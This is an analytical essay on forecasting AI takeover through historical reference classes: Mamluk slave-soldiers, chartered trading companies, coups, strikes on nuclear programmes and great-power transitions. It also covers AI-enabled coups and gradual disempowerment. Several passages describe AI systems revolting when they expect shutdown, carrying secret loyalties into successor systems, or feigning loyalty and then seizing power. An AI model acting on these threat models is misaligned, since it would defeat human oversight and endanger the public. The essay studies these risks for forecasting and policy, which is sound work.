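People are building AI systems to work for them, whereas the conquistadors came from outside the societies they conquered. The Mamluks of Egypt are a closer match in this respect, because they were slave-soldiers who overthrew the dynasty that had bought and trained them.

Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century because they trusted them more than their own relatives and tribal allies. They bought boys from abroad, often Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, and trained them for years. The Mamluks gained their freedom after training but still owed their position to the sultan. Two rules limited their power. Their sons could not become Mamluks, and their land went back to the state when they died.

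In 1250 the Mamluks had just saved Egypt from a crusade led by the king of France. The old sultan had died during the fighting. When his heir, Turanshah, threatened to remove the senior Mamluks, they killed him. To make the change look lawful, they first put the old sultan's widow on the throne, and later a child from the fallen dynasty alongside one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

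Several details of the Mamluk revolt parallel worries about AI. The rulers chose the Mamluks for their ability and trained them to be loyal, and the training seemed to work for years. The rulers came to depend on the Mamluks for defence, so they could not safely dismiss them. The Mamluks revolted when they expected to lose their position, much as an AI system might act because it expected its developers to shut it down. Afterwards the Mamluks bought and trained their own successors. AI systems that trained new AI systems would have the same kind of control over their successors.

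But the Mamluks were human and wanted land, rank and safety, as their masters did. Developers have more influence over an AI system's goals than any sultan had over a soldier's, though they may understand those goals less well. The Mamluk takeover was also far from an extinction. The Mamluks defeated a Mongol army in 1260 and made Cairo one of the largest and richest cities of its time, so many of their subjects may have been better off than under the old dynasty.

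The coup of 1250 doesn't show how often trained servants turn on their masters. The Ottoman janissaries, who began as a corps of enslaved recruits, killed a sultan in 1622 but left his family on the throne, and a later sultan destroyed the corps in 1826. A historian could estimate how often slave-soldiers took supreme power by listing every state that relied on them for at least a generation, including those whose armies stayed loyal, and counting the takeovers.

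The historian would still have to decide whom to include. Most revolts by slaves without weapons or official positions failed, with Haiti the famous exception. A class of all enslaved people would therefore give a much lower rate of takeover than a class of slave-soldiers. Which class is closer to AI depends on what people put AI systems in charge of.

### Possibility and probability

People who warn about superintelligence sometimes assemble dozens of precedents, including computer viruses and even cancer, to show that the danger extends patterns we already know. Such examples are easy to find. A few thousand Normans and their allies took England in 1066. The Manchus entered Beijing in 1644 with the help of a Ming general who wanted them to defeat a rebel army. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in 1917 after securing its bridges, stations and telephone exchange. Brown tree snakes reached Guam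 and wiped out most of its forest birds.

A list like this can't be used to estimate a success rate, however long it gets, because it includes only successes. The rate would come out as 100% whether attempts succeed half the time or once in a thousand. This is a more extreme form of the selection bias in Harvard's file of power transitions, which probably has too few peaceful cases but does include four.

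But a single true story can refute a claim that something can't happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world to take over. The forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 1% if it would and 10% if it wouldn't, which gives an overall forecast of 5.5%. If the forecaster concludes from the story of Cortés that an AI system wouldn't need that much power, the forecast rises to 10%. A forecaster who started out thinking there was only a 10% chance that it would need that much power would move from 9.1% to 10%.

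The story matters most to people who had dismissed takeover as impossible, and it should hardly change the view of anyone who already took the possibility seriously. A forecaster can't get the 10% from the story alone and needs either a class of cases that includes the failures or an argument about how AI systems will behave. Kokotajlo's written claim is suitably modest. He says only that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

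### Arguments over which class to use

The dispute over reference classes for AI is much older than Freitas-Groff's exercise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people were using the outside view to end arguments.

Yudkowsky accepts the experiments that made the outside view popular. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so their record was a better guide than their plans. Yudkowsky compares predicting from such a record to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws, because the past cases are numerous and resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another.

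Predictions about self-improving AI did not meet that standard. One participant in the debate grouped them with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared self-improving AI to earlier jumps in the rate of growth. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years and industrial economies eventually doubled about every 15, so he expected the next economy to double every week or two. Yudkowsky suggested grouping it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would imply enormous change. These comparisons led to incompatible predictions, and the data gave no reason to prefer any one of them.

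Yudkowsky suspected that people search for the reference class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as neutral. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the conversation and had spent years debating the details. He thought the two sides should compare how well the concepts they rely on, such as "growth" or "intelligence", have worked in other predictions. This proposal is sensible, but it needs a record of predictions about comparable events, which we lack for AI takeover.

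Kokotajlo raises a related problem in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). People had begun to use "outside view" for trend lines, expert surveys, gut feelings and a dislike of strange ideas, which gave all of these the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting tournaments. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using instead. On his account, an analogy is like a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. One reviewer thought dropping the term went too far, because the broad distinction between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms is still useful. The advice to name the method is hard to fault, and following it would make clear that the conquistadors are an analogy and the sixteen transitions are at least an attempt at a reference class.

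Yudkowsky's barrel also suggests a way to compare the classes, which is to check whether the new case resembles the past cases about as much as they resemble one another. The Harvard file fails this test because its pairs of states are much more like one another than any of them is like humans and AI. The record of extinct megafauna fails too. Past inventions do better, because printing, dynamite and nuclear weapons differ so much from one another that AI may be no more unusual than the rest. But because they vary so much, a forecaster has little reason to expect AI to turn out like the earlier inventions.

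Freitas-Groff answers Yudkowsky by treating reference classes as the start of a discussion, and ends up with higher estimates than the classes produce. The spread of the classes' estimates is meant to be informative, and it does show where people disagree. Anyone who wants to reach an extinction risk above 50% from these classes has to rely on what humans did to large animals and explain why AI would not be more like one of the other great apes. Evidence about how capable AI systems are and how quickly they improve can inform that discussion.

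The spread is less useful for judging what range is reasonable, because it depends on which classes the forecaster thought of. Listing six, including some that point to very low risk, partly guards against the selective search that Yudkowsky describes. But the six leave out wars between states, small conquering forces and slave-soldiers, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that others are probably missing. Adding a class would raise the average if its newcomers often won, or lower it if the class consisted mostly of failed revolts.

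## AI companies and governments

The Mamluks of Egypt already commanded an army when they turned on their sultan. No AI company has an army, and every AI company operates under the laws of a government that it might come to rival. The Belfer Center's cases include no companies, so they don't bear directly on a shift of power between an AI company and a government. The closest historical cases are trading companies that acquired territory, coups, and industries that governments took over.

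### What an AI company depends on

A rising state has its own courts, soldiers and land, but an AI company keeps its offices, staff and most of its computers inside a state that can fine it, arrest its managers or forbid it to sell a product. The company needs electricity from a grid that the state regulates, and chips from a few manufacturers whose exports governments control. It may also earn part of its income from government contracts.

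A government that fears an AI company can act against it by legal order, without a war. In the theory of preventive war, a declining side is more willing to strike early when fighting would destroy little, and a legal order destroys very little. If the theory applies here at all, it predicts that governments will move against AI companies early and often, through licensing rules, bans and seizures.

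Some of these dependencies could weaken. A company can build its own power stations, though they would still be on the state's territory. Chips are harder to replace, but those already installed would keep working if the supply stopped. Contracts could come to favour the company if the government could no longer manage without its systems. The company could also gain military power without its own weapons if the armed forces came to depend on its systems. The law would stay the same, but a government can enforce it only if officials can find out what the company is doing and have people who will carry out their orders.

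### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it build forts, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. For a long time these powers made little difference. In the 1680s the company fought the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost so badly that its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

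By the 1750s the Mughal Empire was breaking up, and its governor in Bengal, the nawab, ruled more or less independently. The nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the East India Company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it with troops from Madras and ships of the Royal Navy, then made a secret deal with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar's part of the army stood aside. The company then made Mir Jafar nawab. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000.

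The British government took control of the East India Company in stages. In 1772 the company ran out of money and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, on condition that it accept a governor-general and show ministers its correspondence about revenue and military affairs. A 1784 law put a government board above the company's directors. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. After a large uprising in 1857 that began among the company's Indian soldiers, the Crown took over its territory and army.

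Whether a forecaster counts the East India Company as a case of takeover depends on which government they treat as the state. Bengal's rulers let the company trade on their land, and it overthrew them. Britain, which had chartered the company, never lost the ability to overrule it, although it took a century to use that ability in full. An American AI company's relationship with the American government resembles the East India Company's with Britain, but its relationship with a small country that runs its ministries on the AI company's systems looks more like the East India Company's with Bengal.

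Other chartered companies that governed territory also lost it to their home states or to successors those states chose. The Dutch state took over the Dutch East India Company in the 1790s, the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its land to Canada in 1870, and Britain ended the rule of the Royal Niger Company in 1900 and of the British South Africa Company in the 1920s. Including the English East India Company, none of the five companies defeated its home government. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance that the next such company would do so is about 8%, and the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 43%.

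Even 8% would mean little for AI, because none of the five companies tried to overthrow its home government. The East India Company's army was also about six months from London by sea, so the company could not have threatened ministers with it, whereas an AI company's systems might be running in ministers' own offices. The British government also had leverage because the company kept needing money and had to renew its charter every twenty years. AI companies need a lot of money too, but they can raise it from private investors and don't need a charter.

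### What coup data count

Coups are a more promising reference class in one respect, because researchers have recorded hundreds of them, including failures. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers, ministers or other people inside the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup by Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

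Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 possible coups, then rejected about 800 after checking them against news reports. In 167 of the rejected cases nobody had openly challenged the leader, and most of these were plots or rumours. Excluding them makes the data more reliable, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests, but it also removes real plots that the conspirators abandoned after judging their chances.

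*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses the same definition, counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. The NewsHawks gives a success rate of 49.7% for an earlier version with 475 attempts, so the rate has been stable as the data have grown. Powell announced on the project's website in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset covering 1945 to 2023, has 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Its success rate is 56% excluding conspiracies, or 44% counting them as failures.

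A forecaster can't use 50% as the chance that an AI company or anyone else will seize power, because it is a rate per attempt. Plotters who fail face prison, exile or death, so they mostly act when they expect to win. Suppose success would gain them $G$, failure would lose them $L$, and they put their chance of success at $q$. They should act only if

$$qG > (1-q)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

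Suppose 1,000 groups would like to take power. For 900 of them the chance of success is 5%, for the other 100 it is 50%, and only those 100 act. A researcher would record 100 attempts and a success rate of 50%, although the average chance across all the groups is under 10%. If a new technology then raised the chance to 50% for 400 of the weaker groups, there would be 500 attempts and 250 successful coups instead of 50. The success rate would still be 50%, so a forecaster who looked only at that rate would miss the fivefold increase in successful coups.

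*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* records 491 coup attempts over more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is about a 4% chance of an attempt and a 2% chance of a successful coup in an average country in an average year. The risk varies widely between countries, and coups have been rare in established democracies such as the United States, where many leading AI companies are based.

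Powell and Thyne's definition also counts only attempts by people inside the state, so the head of a private company who seized power would not appear in their data unless officials or soldiers joined in. They also removed 52 cases in which a leader already in office illegally took more power. Iran's 1953 coup is included because Iranians carried it out, though it probably wouldn't have happened without the CIA. Two years earlier, the prime minister it removed had led the nationalisation of a British oil company. A list of coups doesn't record that fact, which a historian interested in companies and governments would want in the data.

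### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup largely excludes the first two groups.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to a single leader. They describe a military that buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

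AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose company had automated its own research could tell its AI systems to build the next generation to secretly serve the executive, and that generation would build the same loyalty into its successors. Years later, an army might buy one of these systems without knowing this. Auditors might not find the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than theirs, or if the company refused to show them how it had trained the system.

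Finally, a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will have about $10^{23}$ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for one human brain run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, so if AI used computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

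copies, from a million to ten billion. A plotter could set them to designing weapons, breaking into military networks or planning a campaign. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so control of part of the armed forces might be enough.

Plotters have usually lacked loyal soldiers, secrecy and planning. If AI that can provide these arrives, there is good reason to expect more attempts than the historical rate implies, but no basis for a new rate, because Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would try. Loyal robots and AI with secret loyalties also become dangerous only once armies and governments have handed important work to AI. Governments would have AI too, and several competing companies could check one another's systems. Davidson and colleagues accept that the danger is much greater with a single leading project.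 They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military systems to stage a coup.

A coup of this kind could also end in AI takeover. If the plotter's AI systems only pretended to be loyal, they could take power from the plotter after a successful coup. In an online discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter adds that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out and can't easily use people to keep those systems in check.

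### Governments that took over an industry

A government worried about AI companies could take control of them. The United States did this with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it, while private firms ran many of the plants under contract. Companies did not resist much, since the government had paid for nearly everything during the war and was the only customer. In 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors under licence.

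The outcome was different for steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's main steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not seize the mills without authorization from Congress. Truman returned them, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

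AI has military importance, as nuclear energy does, but its ownership is more like that of steel, because private investors paid for most of the data centres. If the steel case is the better guide, a company's best protection against its government is to go to court, where the outcome would depend on what the legislature had authorised. These two cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments succeed against companies.

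State control would also shift the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe from companies to governments. A president who ran the only advanced AI project would have the same exclusive access that they fear a chief executive could have. They advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

### Attacks on a rival's programme

A government has far less legal power over an AI project in another country than over one at home, so it may consider sabotage or an air strike. This is a conflict between states, and the closest historical record is that of nuclear programmes.

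In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that both were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Unlike a list of wars, their data include some cases in which a state considered an attack but did not carry it out.

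Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at a German-controlled heavy water plant in 1943, and Allied bombers later attacked the plant. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Much of that effort survived American bombing in 1991, and United Nations inspectors dismantled it afterwards. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

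None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. Iraq did fire missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, but they missed, and the two countries were already exchanging threats in a wider war. The rivals in AI are the United States and China, so the more relevant cases are those in which a great power considered attacking another's nuclear programme. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet programme around 1950 and China's before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969. None of these cases led to an attack. With the Jeffreys prior, they give an estimated probability of attack of about 13%, with an interval that reaches 56%.

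In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, and suggest making it more stable by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on which acts would provoke which responses, and letting rivals inspect some facilities.

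*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is among the papers that criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack that everybody would notice, whereas the threat of sabotage has to deter a research project whose progress is mostly invisible. This is the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025). A rival might miss a breakthrough that needed few new chips, or might attack because of a false alarm.

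False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are close to a decisive advantage, that spies notice 80% of those, and that they wrongly raise the alarm about 10% of the rest. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1}\approx 30\%.$$

If deterrence works well and only 1% of projects go that far, the figure falls to about 7%. So the better the threat works, the more likely any attack would hit a project that had stayed within the limits. Inspections would reduce this risk, which makes them the most valuable part of the proposal, but states would have to agree to them first.

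Sabotaging a state's AI project might not achieve much. A bombed reactor takes years to replace, but a government can copy an AI model to another site in advance, and its engineers keep their knowledge. Iraq's response to Israel's 1981 raid on its Osirak reactor suggests that a state attacked once would hide its next project better. The threat of sabotage is most credible against very large data centres, which are visible from space and hard to move.

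### Who could compel whom in late 2026

Governments used their power over AI companies several times in 2026. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included few details about the security concern. The company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. It believed officials were worried about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but it had seen the method used only to find minor, already known software flaws.

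Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the company still had not learned the reason, and that the Pentagon had earlier labelled it a supply chain risk. With a letter, the government kept a leading company's best products off the market for eighteen days, a kind of control that Britain probably did not have over Germany in 1907.

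The European Union has comparable legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), test the models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can't shut down a data centre in Texas, and its strongest penalty, withdrawing a model, would also hurt the European firms and public offices that use it, especially if they rely on it heavily.

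American officials had less obvious control over research that had not yet led to a product. In the second half of 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the government. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

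Reports conflict on what the government asked for. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request. Anthropic (2026) announced no pause in its joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

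If there was a request, it was much weaker than the order in June, and the companies felt free to argue publicly against slowing down. The government might still have been able to force them to stop. VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models, and he likens this to a secret system of regulation. On this evidence, American officials can block the release of a model within hours, but nobody has yet tested in public whether they can stop a line of research inside a company.

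Officials also relied on the companies to learn what the unreleased models could do. From 1773 onward, the East India Company's directors had to show their letters to ministers because Parliament had made this a condition of a loan. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries promptly and then worked with the government on the response. If they had kept quiet, officials would have had to find the weaknesses themselves, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models for such dangers.

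## From the chance of war to the chance of takeover

American officials and AI companies contested control of AI several times in 2026 without violence. AI systems could also gain control without violence, and humans could win a war against them. So even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of such a war would not know the chance of a takeover.

### Who ended on top

The Belfer Center coded its sixteen cases by whether the two sides fought, but it usually also noted in its case histories who came out ahead. The table below is based on a new reading of those histories, not on the Center's own coding. A rising power counts as ending on top if it held the leading position in the contested region or domain when the rivalry ended.

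| | Rising power ended on top | Rising power did not |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 6 cases: Hapsburgs, Ottoman Empire, Sweden, Britain (1763), Prussia (1871), Japan (1905) | 6 cases: England (1674), France (1815), Russia (1856), Germany (1918), Germany (1945), Japan (1945) |
| **No war** | 3 cases: Spain, United States, Germany (1990s) | 1 case: Soviet Union |

Rising powers that went to war became dominant in half the cases. Napoleonic France, Germany (twice) and Japan in the Second World War all fought and lost. The United States replaced Britain without fighting, and among the four peaceful cases, only the Soviet Union failed to become dominant.

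Two of the entries are debatable. The Ottomans had beaten the Hapsburgs by 1547, when the archduke of Austria agreed to pay tribute for the small part of Hungary he kept, but the Hapsburgs won most of Hungary back by 1699. Spain got most of the Americas, but Portugal kept its trade with India and Africa. If the Ottomans and Spain are both counted as failures, rising powers succeeded in 5 of 12 wars and 2 of 4 peaceful cases. Either way, rising powers did at least as well in peace as in war, though four peaceful cases are far too few to show that peace helps them.

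A war between rivals sometimes benefits a third party. Britain helped defeat Germany twice, but over the same decades it lost its leading position to its ally, the United States. After 1945 the Soviet Union dominated the eastern half of Europe, and the western half relied on American military power. A war between two countries over AI might also weaken both and mainly benefit the AI systems that each had put in charge of its defence.

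Losing first place is also much milder than a takeover. Britain kept its own government, laws and army after the United States overtook it. The sixteen cases include twelve wars and nine displacements, but in none of them did the rising power gain lasting control of the ruling power's own country. The German occupation of France in the Second World War came closest, and it lasted four years.

With the Jeffreys prior, no takeovers in sixteen cases gives an estimate of 0.5/17, or about 3%. That figure is no better suited to AI than 75% is. A state that loses its lead can fall back on its own territory, but AI systems would operate inside every country. The file also doesn't count conquests such as the Ottoman destruction of the Mamluk Empire as cases, and mentions that one only as a step in the Ottomans' rise.

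### Losing control without a war

Humans could lose control peacefully by accepting a bad bargain with stronger AI systems, as the bargaining model allows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any confrontation, and without AI systems working together to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and even a dictator needs most people to go along. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and by the paper's figures about 60% of GDP had gone to pay for labour for over a century.

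If AI systems can do nearly all the work, that dependence ends. A company that insists on human supervision loses business to one that does not, so managers hand over decisions even when they would rather keep them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend money to influence the state and public opinion.

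The outcome could be mild or terrible. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while making a shrinking share of decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art for a wider audience than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

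Whether this counts as a takeover depends on whether people could reverse it. AI systems would have only delegated authority as long as people could take control back, even if they chose not to. If people wanted control back and couldn't get it, AI systems would hold power against their will, even though people had agreed to every step.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is open to doubt, because workers who lost their incomes would still have votes for some years, and a collapse in consumer spending could cut off the money that pays for AI development. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that people may not manage to coordinate because pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. History can't settle the matter, since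 every known large society has needed human labour. Counting wars doesn't help either, because this kind of takeover involves no war.

### How far the war count moves a forecast

A simple calculation shows how much the war rate matters. Let $c$ be the chance of a contest, meaning that AI systems become strong enough to challenge humans and have aims that conflict with theirs. Let $w$ be the chance that a contest leads to war, $v$ the chance that AI systems win such a war, and $u$ the chance that they prevail if there is no war. The chance of a takeover through a contest is

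$$T = c\,[\,wv + (1-w)u\,].$$

Suppose $c$ is 20%, $v$ is 50% and $u$ is 30%. These numbers are illustrative and not based on data. For $w$, a forecaster might use Harvard's 75%, the roughly 50% found in other counts of overtakings, or the 17% estimated from the two cases since 1945.

| War rate in a contest, $w$ | Chance of war | Takeover by war | Takeover without war | Total chance of takeover |
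|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 9.0% |

Using the highest war rate instead of the lowest makes war more than four times as likely but adds only 2.3 percentage points to the chance of takeover, because most of the extra violent takeovers replace peaceful ones. The war count therefore matters a good deal for forecasting how many people a conflict with AI would kill, but much less for forecasting who ends up in control.

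The sampling uncertainty in Harvard's count also makes little difference here. Its 95% interval of 51% to 90% corresponds to a takeover chance between 8.0% and 9.6%, whereas doubling the chance of a contest to 40% doubles every figure in the last column. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on estimating $c$.

The formula can also be written as

$$T = c\,[\,u + w(v-u)\,],$$

which shows that the war rate enters only through the difference between $v$ and $u$. If AI systems are exactly as likely to prevail in peace as in war, the war rate drops out altogether. With both at 40%, the chance of takeover is 8% whether war is certain or impossible.

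This is most likely to happen when one side is much stronger. AI systems vastly more powerful than humans, which Goldstein leaves out, would almost surely win a war and would probably get their way without one, so $v$ and $u$ would both be near 100%. For very weak AI systems, both would be near zero. The war rate can make a large difference to the chance of takeover only when AI systems' power is between these extremes.

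A higher war rate can even make takeover less likely. In the recoded Harvard cases, rising powers ended on top in 50% of wars and 75% of peaceful transitions. With those values for $v$ and $u$, and $c$ still at 20%, raising the war rate from 17% to 75% lowers the chance of takeover from 14% to 11%. Four peaceful cases are too few to support the 75%, but the theory of preventive war gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. It predicts that a declining power attacks early, while it can still win. If humans fought AI systems only at that stage, they would usually win, and the greater danger would be a long peace in which AI systems kept gaining power.

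The war rate matters a lot only if a contest is likely and AI systems depend on violence to win. Suppose someone estimates an 80% chance of a contest, a 90% chance that AI systems would win a war, and only a 5% chance that they would prevail without one. Then a war rate of 17% gives a takeover chance of 16%, and a war rate of 75% gives 55%. A person with these views has good reason to argue about Harvard's coding. But anyone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously will think a 5% chance of prevailing without war is too low.

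The calculation also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which may not involve a contest and so needs a separate term. If it has a 5% chance of happening when there is no contest, it adds 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 percentage points, to every total. The choice of war rate then changes the total by an even smaller proportion.

The other route is rivalry between states, which may lead both sides to neglect safety. If a forecaster uses the historical record to raise the chance of a contest from 20% to 25%, and the war rate also rises from 50% to 75%, the takeover chance rises from 8% to 11%, with only one of those three percentage points coming from the war rate.

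### How people have forecast the risk

The best-known attempt to break the problem into steps came from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, for events by 2070. He gave 65% to people being able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level, and 80% to strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. The remaining numbers were 65% for some of these systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% for this growing until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, and 95% for that being an existential catastrophe:

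$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 5\%.$$

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. None of the steps is the probability of a war. A count of past wars could affect only the fifth number, and raising that from 40% to 45% would raise the chance of permanent disempowerment from 5.4% to 6.1%. The method lets a critic attack a single step, but a long chain can understate the risk if someone forgets a route to disaster or treats related steps as independent.

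In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

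The dispute centred on base rates of technological catastrophe, not of war between states. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, neither side moved the other much, apparently because one gave more weight to these base rates and the other to what is unusual about AI. A 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This is a reason not to assume that AI will improve at the pace of earlier technologies, although forecasters can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its dangers.

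In April and May 2023, the institute examined the disagreement more closely by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were worried (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Some of this gap was about timing. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

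The forecasts also depended on the definition of existential catastrophe, which was extinction or a collapse in population or economic output from which humanity never recovered. A takeover that left many people alive in a booming economy would not have counted, so the same people might give takeover a much higher probability. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within five years, the worried group's median rose to 32% and the sceptics' to 1%.

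Surveys of AI researchers come closer to takeover because they ask about disempowerment as well as extinction. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are unusually worried, and similar selection affects expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that different wording produces substantially different answers.

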